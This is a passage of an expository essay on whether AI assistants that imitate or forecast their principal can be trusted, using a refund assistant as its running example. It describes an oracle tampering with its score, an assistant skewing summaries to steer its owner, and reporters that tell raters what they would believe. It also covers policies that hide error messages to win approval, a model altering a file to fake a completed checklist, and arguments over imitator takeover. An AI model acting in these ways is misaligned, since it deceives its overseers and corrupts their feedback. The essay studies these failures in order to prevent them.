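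That error is a defect for an investor. It matters less for the refund assistant, whose job is to supply the judgment the owner would have made without its help. If she approves 70% of requests unaided, 0.7 is the right forecast for that purpose, whatever she would do after reading the forecast.

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* equates this design with Christiano's, because hiding the answer just means selecting the case for training. But Wei Dai thought calling such oracles safe was misleading because, for instance, an attacker might take control of the record of answers, or training might produce a model that aims at something other than its score on the current case. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a physical computer calculates the score, so a capable model might tamper with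 it. Wei Dai came to think that training would have to produce a model that ignores any influence it has on the recorded answers, even if it finds a way to change them.

### Influence that blinding doesn't remove

Even if the owner can't see the forecast for one request, the forecasts she has seen for others may influence her. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people faced a version of Newcomb's paradox, in which the payoff depends on what a predictor has already guessed the person will choose. In one study, 201 people made the same choice in five rounds and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. The predictions became more accurate because people changed their behavior, not because the AI improved. The owner's payoff doesn't depend on the forecast in this way, so the effect on her may be weaker.

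The assistant's earlier actions may also change her views. Suppose it pays 90% of one kind of request because its forecasts are too high. After a year, she may have come to see generous refunds as shop policy and approve 90% of these requests herself, even in blind reviews. An honest forecast then has an expected log score of −0.33, up from −0.61 when she approved 70%. Training on one case at a time doesn't reward the assistant for causing this change, because its forecast had no effect on her answer to that case. But it doesn't prevent the change either, and someone checking the record would see only that the forecasts had become more accurate.

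A developer who compared assistants by their total score over the year would reward the change. Ofer, commenting on Wei Dai's post, gave an extreme example in which a training algorithm scrambles a model's weights whenever the model fails on a case. Models whose behavior makes later cases easier last longest. Christiano replied that most commonly used algorithms don't optimize across cases this way. A shop could look for such effects by having someone who has never worked with the assistant judge some of the same requests, although a difference might also reflect that person's own views.

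Hiding one assistant's prediction may not be enough if the owner can still see another's. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first may then be predicting a world in which people have read the second's answer. If the owner uses both a refund assistant and a fraud detector, each with its own random draw, what she reads from one may influence her choice when the other's prediction is hidden. Using a single draw to hide both predictions would avoid this.

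Blinding is hardest when the owner can't judge a request without help. A dispute might involve hundreds of messages and a contract in another language, so she would be guessing without the assistant's summary. If she reads the summary, the assistant is predicting an answer it has helped to produce. Suppose she would have a 60% chance of approving after an even-handed summary and a 95% chance after a one-sided one. An accurate forecast scores −0.67 on average with the even-handed summary and −0.20 with the one-sided one, so the assistant scores better by writing the one-sided summary, even though she never sees the forecast.

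Asking her whether the summary was fair may not reveal the problem. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that tailored its arguments to people's circumstances raised the share who reconsidered a decision from 35.0% to 59.2%, with no detectable change in how people rated the AI. The designer could have the summaries written by a separate model that isn't rewarded for accurate forecasts. This removes the incentive to make her predictable, but her answer still depends on what the summary includes.

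## Does acting on an accurate prediction reproduce the principal's conduct?

Suppose the refund assistant's forecasts are calibrated on requests that the owner answered without seeing the forecasts. When it gives approval a probability of 0.7, she approves 70% of the time. The assistant still has to turn that probability into a refund or a refusal.

### Four ways to act on a 70% forecast

The assistant could sample from the forecast, always take the most likely choice, or act only when one choice has a probability above 0.8 and otherwise ask the owner. It could also search by considering many possible responses, predicting how likely she would be to approve each one if asked, and carrying out the one with the highest predicted chance of approval. Suppose the assistant finds a response she has never used, store credit with a 10% bonus, and predicts a 90% chance that she would approve it. The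 table shows what each procedure does with a hundred such requests.

| Procedure | Outcome | Same as her own answer | Questions to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 70 refunds, 30 refusals | 58% | 0 |
| Take the likeliest choice | 100 refunds | 70% | 0 |
| Act above 0.8, otherwise ask | About 70 refunds, 30 refusals | 100% | 100 |
| Search for approval | 100 store credits | 0% | 0 |

Sampling gets the total right but often gets individual requests wrong. It grants about 21 refunds she would have refused and refuses about 21 she would have paid. Taking the most likely choice agrees with her more often, but all 30 of its errors are refunds she would have refused. A shop might prefer sampling if it has budgeted for 70 refunds in a hundred, but might not if it cares most about giving each customer the answer she would probably give. Asking her reproduces her decisions because she makes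 them herself, so it saves her no work on these requests.

A model that searches for responses the principal would approve of no longer reproduces her conduct, even if she likes the result, because approving a response is different from choosing it. A model trained only on her choices also has little evidence about responses she never considered.

Sampling can also fail to reproduce her consistency. Suppose she sticks to an answer once she has given it. If the assistant makes a fresh draw each time, a customer can resubmit a refused request, and three attempts give a 97% chance of at least one approval.

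### A guarantee for sampling

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes the best theoretical case for sampling. *Behavior cloning* means training a model to predict an expert's recorded decisions, then letting the model decide in the expert's place. The paper examines how much worse the results can be than the expert's in tasks that involve many decisions in a row, such as a long dispute with a customer.

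They compare the probabilities of complete records of a task when the owner decides (P) and when the assistant samples from its forecasts (Q). The gap between the two is the squared *Hellinger distance*,

D² = the sum over all possible records of (√P − √Q)².

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no records in common.

The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of the decisions in it and of the events in between, such as the customer's replies. How customers respond to a given decision doesn't depend on which model the trainer picks. The model with the best total log score on the decisions is therefore also the one that gives the complete records the highest probability. A standard result about fitting distributions in this way then gives

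D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of recorded tasks and N is the number of policies the model could have learned. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. With 1,000 possible policies, 10,000 recorded tasks and δ = 0.05, D² is at most about 0.002. A language model can represent far more than 1,000 policies, so the example only illustrates how the bound works.

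The last step turns this distance into a bound on lost reward. Let R be the range of total reward that a task can bring, by whatever standard the owner cares about, which the trainer doesn't need to know. If the owner always makes the same choice in the same situation, letting the assistant decide lowers the average reward by at most 4R × D², or 0.8% of R in the example.

If the owner and the assistant work through identical copies of a task, they see the same events until their choices first differ. The chance that their choices ever differ is therefore the same in her copy as in the assistant's, so records of her tasks are enough to limit the errors in tasks the assistant runs. The assistant loses nothing if their choices never differ and at most R if they do, which is why the task's length does not appear in the bound.

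This argument fails if the owner's choices are partly random, because even a perfect copy of her would often choose differently. The loss is then at most R times D, the square root of D², which comes to 4.5% of R in the example. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) states this simple version of the bound. Reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many records, compared with ten times as many when her choices are fixed. Foster and colleagues prove a bound that is lower when her random choices make little difference to the total reward. They also show that no training method can avoid the slower rate in general, even if it can consult her during training.

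The guarantee covers an assistant that samples its choices from the predicted probabilities. An assistant that always took the likeliest choice would pay every request of a kind the owner pays 70% of the time, however small D² was. New tasks must also resemble the recorded ones, and the model must be able to represent the owner's way of deciding using only the information it sees. The model must apply what it learns at one stage of a task to other stages, since learning a separate policy for each stage would make log N grow with the task's length. R must also stay the same as tasks get longer. If every decision can gain or lose a dollar, the bound on the total loss grows with the number of decisions, though the bound per decision doesn't.

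Foster and colleagues tested the result with experts that were themselves neural networks, so the imitators could represent them. For a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss relative to the expert's reward did not grow noticeably with the length of the task, but it did grow when the task was to close strings of brackets in the right order. Longer strings required a more complex network to represent the expert, which broke one of the conditions for a constant bound.

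### A small loss of score and ten disasters

Suppose the owner has a probability of 0.0001 per decision of doing something disastrous, such as emailing her customer database to a stranger, and the assistant gives that act a probability of 0.01. Its expected loss of log score per decision is

0.0001 × log(0.0001/0.01) + 0.9999 × log(0.9999/0.99) ≈ 0.0095.

An assistant might predict a 1% chance that its owner would choose a disastrous act when the true chance is 0.01%. Under the log score, its expected loss from this error is about the same as from forecasting 0.76 for a request with a 70% chance of approval. Under the Brier score, the expected loss is only 0.0001. But if the assistant makes 1,000 such decisions by sampling from its prediction, it can expect to commit the disastrous act ten times, while the owner's expected number is 0.1.

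Foster and colleagues' result still holds, because it concerns the distance over a whole task. Over a task of 1,000 such decisions, D² is 1.97, close to its maximum of 2, and the lost log score adds up to 9.5. A developer who looks only at the average score per decision could easily overlook this. Even a small D² may allow large losses if R includes a disaster. For example, if a million dollars can be lost on a task, a bound of 0.8% of R still allows an average loss of $8,000 per task.

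The assistant could refuse to sample any choice with a forecast probability below 2%. This would prevent the disaster, but it would also block the vital remark that Yudkowsky imagined an overseer making in one round out of a hundred. Both have a forecast probability of 1%, so the designer needs other information to tell them apart, such as a list of acts that always require the owner's consent.

Perfect forecasts wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an assistant may make far more decisions than its principal did. A principal who makes 1,000 decisions a year and commits a disastrous act about once a decade does so in about 1 in 10,000 decisions. An assistant that samples from exactly her probabilities a million times a year commits the act about 100 times a year.

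### Errors that compound

Suppose an assistant makes an error on one decision in a thousand in situations like those in the owner's records. An error puts it in a situation she would never have got into, where it gets every later decision wrong. On average, it makes about 4.9 errors over 100 decisions, compared with 0.1 if errors had no further effect, and about 19 over 200 decisions. Ross and Bagnell found in 2010 that losses can grow with the square of a task's length in this way, and many researchers concluded that imitators need to consult the expert during training.

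Longer records also contain more decisions to learn from, so Foster and colleagues' bound doesn't grow this fast. Under their conditions, training on the log score limits the chance of making any error in the whole task, so the error rate per decision has to fall as tasks get longer.

The protection weakens if the model can't represent the owner's way of deciding. Rohatgi and colleagues show that training on the log score may then fail to find the best model available. Even if some model has a squared distance of 0.001 from the expert being imitated over the whole task, training can settle on one whose squared distance grows in proportion to the number of decisions. They prove that any method can have this problem if it just adds up a loss for each decision. A different method avoids it in principle, but takes an impractical amount of computation.

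Imitation can be even less reliable when actions lie on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that is stable under the expert's control. This happens because the imitator's small mistakes feed back through the system.

Language models can also make more mistakes after seeing their own. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a simple task. Each turn supplied a word, and the model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. They suggest this happens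 because models are trained to predict likely continuations, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, so it may matter less for an assistant that works through each request first.

Forecasting tests can hide such failures because they usually give the model the person's real earlier choices. Suppose the owner approves 50 requests, hears about a fraud, and refuses the next 50. An assistant that always predicts she will repeat her last choice gets 98 of 99 predictions right. If it instead decides all 100 requests without her, it repeats its own first choice every time.

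Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar gap in Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. In one task, the player repeatedly chooses between two options, one that pays off 80% of the time and one that pays off 20% of the time, and the two swap after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than the Llama model it was fine-tuned from. When it played on its own, it adapted less well than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. In another task, Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialized model but, unlike them, did not explore more when it had more rounds left.

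*Centaur* (2024) had reported the opposite, that the model behaved much like people when its own responses replaced theirs. The two results come from different tests, so they don't settle how well Centaur simulates people in general. But they do show that a developer should test an assistant on sequences of its own decisions as well as on the principal's.

### Mistaking its own actions for the principal's

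An assistant can go wrong even with perfect forecasts if it treats its own actions as evidence about the principal. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. If the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to having found the prize, when the chance is one half.

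The same can happen with refunds. The owner in the earlier example approves 95% of requests from customers she remembers and 45% from an equal number she doesn't, and the assistant can't tell the two groups apart. Once she approves a customer's first request, the forecast for his next one should rise from 0.70 to 0.79. If the assistant approved the first request by a random draw, it has learned nothing about him, and the forecast should stay at 0.70. An assistant that ignores this difference will, over many requests, come to treat a random half of the customers as people she remembers. Its overall pattern of approvals would look like hers, but it would often favor the wrong customers.

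Ortega and colleagues solve this problem by treating the model's own actions as *interventions*, choices imposed from outside that carry no information about what the expert knew. In the box example, the chance that the prize is in box 1 stays at one half after the model picks that box, and changes only when the box opens. The problem doesn't arise if the model sees everything the expert used to decide. Otherwise, the assistant's records should at least mark who made each decision, and the owner should sometimes say what she would do in situations the assistant has created.

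Language models may already distinguish their own text from other people's to some extent. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models trained further after initial next-word prediction implicitly recognize their own output, and that their predictions become more concentrated when they do. A model could still recognize its own output without drawing the right conclusions from that. Because this recognition changes the model's predictions, probabilities measured on the owner's past conversations may also differ from those the assistant uses when continuing its own.

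### Searching for approval finds the predictor's errors

Suppose the assistant considers 1,000 replies to a request, each with a 70% chance of the owner's approval. Its estimates of that chance are right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of five percentage points. If it picks a reply without looking at the estimates, the expected error is zero. If it picks the reply with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 86%, but the owner will still approve only 70% of the time. Picking the highest estimate favors overestimates, and the size of the overestimate tends to grow with the number of replies considered.

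The harm is greater if a fault in the predictor makes it overrate a few replies. Suppose one kind of reply, which flatters the owner and invents a shop policy, gets a predicted approval of 0.99 when the true figure is 0.05. If the assistant writes such a reply once in a thousand attempts, sampling one reply per request produces it in one request in a thousand. A search over 1,000 sampled replies will find at least one such reply 63% of the time, and will choose it unless another reply scores higher.

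Developers often use a KL penalty to keep a model close to one that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protects less than it seems to. If a model always does something that the imitator does with probability p, its divergence from the imitator is log(1/p). If the owner would commit a disastrous act with probability 0.0001, a model that always commits it has a divergence of 9.2 from her, but only 4.6 from an imitator that gives the act a probability of 0.01. If she would never commit it, the divergence from her is infinite, but the divergence from the imitator is still 4.6.

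An imitator can't give such acts a probability of zero, because it has too little evidence about unfamiliar situations to rule them out. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that favors simple explanations. One explanation of a person's record is that she acts like an ordinary person. Another is that she will do so until some unprecedented event, and then do whatever maximizes a certain reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second explanation is only a little more complex than the first, and both fit the record equally well. The predictor therefore has to give the second some weight, which a reward-seeking model can exploit when the event occurs. More data on her behavior helps extremely slowly, because simple events keep happening for the first time.

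Nobody can compute this ideal predictor, but the researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. They trained it to play a teacher, rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies, and capped its total divergence from the original Mixtral at 10 or 20 per conversation. With the cap at 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because the original model also tends to continue a silence once it has begun. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the silent teacher's 89% of the time.

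With a cap of 10, training can still make a model always do something that the original model does once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a shy student's remarks with silence. Sampling from the original model would rarely produce such a teacher, but the training selected for one.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

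The rule of asking below 0.8 doesn't distinguish whether the owner's choices vary or the model has learned too little about them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that can tell these cases apart. It keeps several models of the person that fit her record well, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks her with the remaining probability.

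Suppose three models estimate the probability of approval as 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75. The assistant uses the lowest estimate for each action, so it approves with probability 0.60, refuses with probability 0.25 and asks with the remaining 0.15. If all three estimates were 0.70, it would approve with probability 0.70, refuse with probability 0.30 and never ask. As long as one of the models is correct, the assistant never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the owner would. In the disaster example, one plausible model with the correct probability of 0.0001 is enough to keep the assistant's own probability at or below that figure.

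Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the imitator asks questions less often over time, and that events that are unlikely when the person acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts. They illustrated the method with an agent who picks restaurants for three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models. In 20 runs, it asked an average of about 487 questions, roughly 4% of the requests, and no client quit.

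In the restaurant example, the correct model was in the set from the start. For a language model, nobody knows how to build a set of alternatives that reliably includes the correct one, or one close enough. Copies trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, as the eight photo-labeling networks did.

### Could an imitator take control?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator away from terrible imitations.

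They answer six objections. Three of them concern a part of the imitator that might pursue goals of its own:

- Yudkowsky suggested that good prediction requires choosing what to pay attention to, and that whatever makes those choices might seize resources in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only ever affected a computation, so it has no reason to model their effects on the outside world.
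- Yudkowsky also pointed out that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. They reply that computing a plan doesn't carry it out, just as writing an email in a simulation doesn't send it.
- Hubinger and colleagues described a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that if this part does nothing useful in training except let the imitation through, training will tend to replace it with something simpler. They admit that this is not a knockdown argument, since it depends on how the network is built.

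The other objections concern what an imitator might infer from its data. David Krueger, an AI researcher, worried that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler description of some human behavior than "achieve it as a person would". Cohen and Hutter answer that the whole record shows people not planning optimally, and that a capable predictor would learn this. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that infers it is a character in a story about a superintelligence. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author couldn't write a plan that would work, so an imitation of one wouldn't either. Christiano proposed that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that distant intelligent beings produced its data and will insert harmful "mistakes" at a crucial moment. Cohen and Hutter consider this needlessly complicated compared with the hypothesis that the data come directly from the kind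 of world those beings would have copied.

The rare-disaster calculation partly supports their conclusion. Taking control would require a long series of unusual acts. If it took 20, each with an independent probability of 0.01, the chance of sampling all of them would be one in 10⁴⁰. But acts in a series aren't independent. In the teacher experiment, silence was improbable only at the beginning, and once a model has begun an unusual plan, the next step may likewise be probable. The argument therefore depends on the imitator remaining human-like in situations its own errors have created.

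It also doesn't extend to a system that searches for actions with high predicted approval. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents trained to plan over the long term, and they consider those agents dangerous enough to restrict. An assistant trained first to imitate people and then to maximize predicted approval is no longer just an imitator.

### What a copycat can't copy

Christiano's *Against mimicry* considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. He thought the idea more sensible than it first appears. Its main attraction is that the system "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand. If the user has information the system lacks, the system can predict her behavior from the information it has. If she is bad at a task, it can imitate what she would do with another AI's help.

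His main doubt is about what happens when the system can't do what the person does. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but can knock them over just as the person does. If it always knocks them over, it matches her 5% of the time. If it stacks them slowly, it never matches her, because she never takes ten seconds. By several natural measures, including the KL divergence, the best imitation is therefore to fail every time. But the person wants the robot to stack the blocks, even slowly, which she has never demonstrated.

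A refund assistant could face the same problem. Suppose the owner settles 95% of disputes with a phone call and gives up on the rest, and the assistant can't make calls. It would copy her conduct most closely by giving up on every dispute, but she would much rather it sent an email. Christiano's suggestion of recording a person who works through the AI's own controls would help, because she would then have to write emails too. The suggestion wouldn't help the robot if the person were better than the robot at using the same controls.

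Christiano's fallback is to have the system maximize an objective instead, such as a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior. A rater could give a high score to stacking blocks slowly or writing a good email. But if a model predicts those scores and the assistant looks for the action with the highest prediction, it is searching for approval again and can find actions that the model mistakenly scores too high.

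## Would the principal endorse the choices they are predicted to make?

A customer sends a shop a photo of a forged receipt and asks for a refund. The receipt looks ordinary, and the owner approves 95% of requests that come with one like it. She judges requests from the message and the photo alone, so 0.95 is a perfect forecast of whether she would approve this one. But the assistant can also read the shop's order database, which shows that the receipt number belongs to a parcel sent to someone else. If the assistant acts on the forecast, it will refund the customer despite having access to evidence of the forgery.

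The scoring rule and the training have both worked here, so the model predicts what the owner would do with the information, time and mood she would have when asked. Whether she would endorse that choice depends on whether she would approve of it once she knew the facts and had thought about them.

### Where choice and endorsement part

In the forged receipt case, the principal is missing a fact. The database entry doesn't improve the forecast, because she won't see it and so it won't affect her answer. A proper score rewards a model for using information that helps predict her choice, but the entry is relevant only to whether that choice is a good one.

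A principal sometimes has every fact she needs and still makes a predictable mistake. Suppose she works out partial refunds in her head and forgets about discount codes. A customer who paid $80 for a $100 item is due half his money back, and she sends him $50 instead of $40. Because she makes this error consistently, training the model on more of her judgments only raises the probability it assigns to $50.

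The principal may also give in to temptation without being confused about anything. Suppose a friend keeps returning clothes he has worn, and she has resolved to stop refunding them, but she still does so nine times out of ten when he asks. She may even have set up the assistant so that it would refuse him for her. If so, an assistant that acts on a perfect forecast of her behavior would bring back the refunds she wanted to stop.

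Appearances can also mislead the principal, as they misled the people who rated OpenAI's simulated robot hand. This differs from simply lacking a fact because someone can arrange what she sees. If the assistant reports on its own work, a method that rewards predicted approval will reward it for writing reports that look good.

Finally, the principal might want an agent to act differently than she would herself. When a customer shouts at her on the phone, she sometimes pays him to end the call, which is up to her because it's her money and time. She wouldn't want the assistant to do the same, because customers would soon learn that shouting at it gets them money.

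The trainer can close several of these gaps by changing the question or the conditions in which the principal answers it. Asking "What should the assistant do?" solves the case of the shouting customer, and Christiano's coin scheme already asks for feedback on the system's decision. Giving her a calculator solves the case of the discount codes. Asking her about worn clothes on a quiet morning, when no friend is waiting for a reply, probably solves the case of the friend. The score then rewards predicting a better answer. The forged receipt is harder because, although showing her the database entry would work, she doesn't know there is anything to ask for, so the assistant has to bring it up.

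### The human simulator

The shop could train the assistant on the owner's answers to a direct question, "Is this receipt genuine?" Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) why this may not work.

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out one whose footage people would rate highly. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake gets the same rating as one that keeps the real diamond safe. Yet a model that predicts the footage correctly must in some sense represent the swap, since the swap explains why the camera still shows a diamond. The designers therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases in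 which people are confident of the answer.

Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* puts the model's understanding of the situation into words. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would say after watching the footage. They give the same answers on the simple cases, but after a swap that nobody could spot, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. Christiano and colleagues describe this as the difference between what the person *should* believe and what they *would* believe.

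If people mislabel even some of the training cases, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes. Suppose the owner would call the forged receipt genuine with probability 0.95. A simulator reports 0.95, and a translator that draws on the database reports 0.02. Under the log score, the simulator's expected score is −0.20 and the translator's is −3.72. The gap is the KL divergence between the two reports, so the simulator has the higher expected score whenever they differ. Whether the receipt is genuine affects the score only through what the owner says. The simulator also has the higher expected score under every other strictly proper rule.

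If one scored request in a thousand contains such a forgery, the average advantage is only 0.0035 per request, but it favors the same reporter throughout training. If no scored request contains one, the two reporters score equally, and which one training produces depends on factors such as which is easier to learn.

A model that forecasts its principal's choices is a human simulator by design, which is right for that job. It becomes a problem when someone treats its output as an answer about the receipt. Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* adds that "predict how a human would answer" is an especially natural thing for a model to learn if its task already requires predicting humans. The refund assistant's task does require this, so if the shop also trains it to answer questions about receipts, it already has the machinery to predict what a human would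 say instead of reporting the facts about the receipt.

More careful labelers wouldn't remove the problem. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano describes an idealized human who makes no errors of inference. This person correctly weighs everything that could have produced the observations and answers based on that. If 2% of receipts that look like a particular forgery are forged, this person would say the forgery is 98% likely to be genuine. That answer is well calibrated but fails to detect the forgery.

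The owner could ask a friend to submit fake receipts, then label them as fake even if they would fool a reviewer. A reporter that simulates a casual reviewer would then lose points. Christiano and colleagues consider the same strategy for the vault, with one person tampering and another watching, but point out that a reporter could instead simulate a reviewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would catch all the planted forgeries and still miss any that rely on something no person understands. AI assistants that explain new science to the reviewer would help catch more forgeries, but training a network may discover knowledge with less computation than any process would need to explain it.

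The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the organization received 197 proposals, awarded cash prizes to 32 of them, and found counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One family would reward a reporter for giving different answers when reality differs but the footage doesn't. A simulator can earn that reward by picking at random among the situations that fit the footage.

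These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. They say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find when both score equally well. The answer depends on how real networks generalize.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Designers who use people's ratings to choose an assistant's behavior face a closely related problem. A rater sees only part of what the assistant did, forms a belief about the rest, and rates what she believes happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically.

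In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4 to the user, a failed one is worth −6, and each attempt has an even chance of succeeding. If the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant left the computer alone and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so she values an empty log at −0.6.

| Policy | True average value | Average value to the user, judging by the log |
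|---|---|---|
| Leave the computer alone | 0 | −0.6 |
| Try, and show any errors | −1 | −1 |
| Try, and hide any errors | −1 | 1.7 |

Training on her ratings selects the policy that hides errors. A perfect forecast of her ratings would select it too.

For any policy, let J be the true average value and J_obs the average as the rater sees it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overestimates and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates. Then

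J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

If a policy looks at least as good to the principal as the best one but is truly worse, it must raise her overestimates, lower her underestimates, or both, relative to the best policy. Lang and colleagues call the first effect *deceptive inflation*. They use *overjustification* for cases where an assistant gives up real value to correct an unfairly low impression, for instance by filling the log with needless detail about its work. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on the same comparison between what an evaluator sees and the full record.

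This has happened outside toy examples. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a language model that altered a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, which made it appear to have completed a checklist. The paper also cites models that led people with limited time or skill to overrate the models' answers and programs.

They give three reasons why a rater's feedback can miss what she values. She may not see everything the system did. She may see it all but be unable to judge it, as with a long mathematical proof. Or she may judge it correctly but be unable to put a number on how much she cares.

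A rater with access to all the relevant information can still miss a problem through inattention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that people may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that takes effort to notice. Standard reward models treat both cases as a small difference in quality. If the owner is equally likely to pick either of two replies to a customer, and one of them contains a clause promising lifetime returns, a forecast of 0.5 is correct but badly misleading as a guide to whether the replies are equally good.

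As a remedy, Lang and Forré propose modeling what the rater believes. If raters praise the robot because they think it has grasped the ball, the trainer can record that they like grasping and reward grasping from then on. Formally, a rater's feedback is a sum over the features she cares about, where each term is how strongly she believes the feature is present times how much she values it. A trainer who knows the beliefs and the feedback can try to solve for the values, then apply them to what really happened.

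The equations don't always have a single solution. If an owner never suspects forgery, her feedback contains no information about how much she minds it, so any value fits. Planted forgeries would help if the trainer tells her about them, because her ratings would then reflect a belief that the receipt is forged. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the cases she sees are varied enough, in a precise linear sense, to cover every combination of features that can occur.

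The approach treats her answer as evidence about her values instead of as the thing to predict. It needs a good model of her beliefs, though, and nobody has an explicit list of the features a person thinks in. Lang and Forré suggest adapting the internal representations of large AI models for this purpose, but their paper is theoretical and they don't test this.

### Do strong models copy their supervisors' errors?

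Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested how models generalize from a supervisor that makes mistakes in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Nobody has superhuman models for people to supervise, so they used small models to supervise large ones. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They also trained a large model on correct labels, and measured how much of the accuracy gap between it and the small model the first large model recovered.

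When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. The third task, reward modeling, was the closest to forecasting a principal's choices because it involved predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. On that task, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

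The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, but the actual students often agreed more than that. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though training rewarded them for matching the supervisor's labels. In reward modeling, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the end of the first pass through the data.

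Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted its supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

All of this is encouraging for someone who wants correct answers, but a student that beats its supervisor is, for that very reason, an imperfect predictor of its supervisor. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues note, simply fitting the labels should lead to perfect imitation and no gain at all. Later theory makes the connection explicit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a bound of the form

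student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε),

where the misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder that is small under suitable conditions. If the misfit is zero, the bound guarantees no improvement.

Researchers have since proposed several reasons why students don't simply imitate their supervisors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) offers a theory that the student beats its supervisor because it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists others, including stronger constraints on the student and training that stops before the student has absorbed the errors. Both kinds of explanation describe limits on how well the student learns its labels. A developer who collects more judgments and trains for longer to improve forecasts of the owner is relaxing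 such limits.

The type of error also matters. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that the best supervisor for a given student may not be the most accurate one, because only the errors that pass through to the student do harm. Suppose two stand-ins for the owner are each right on 80% of requests. The first errs at random, and the second is wrong about every request that involves a gift. A perfect forecaster of the first gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 every time, so the answer it rates most likely is always right, while a perfect forecaster of the second is confidently wrong about every gift request.

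Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment may understate how hard it will be to avoid imitation. A large model probably doesn't already have a representation of how a small model goes wrong, but future models will probably have very good representations of how people go wrong. The warning applies especially to the refund assistant, because all of its training teaches it how one person decides.

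### Would human oversight have failed too?

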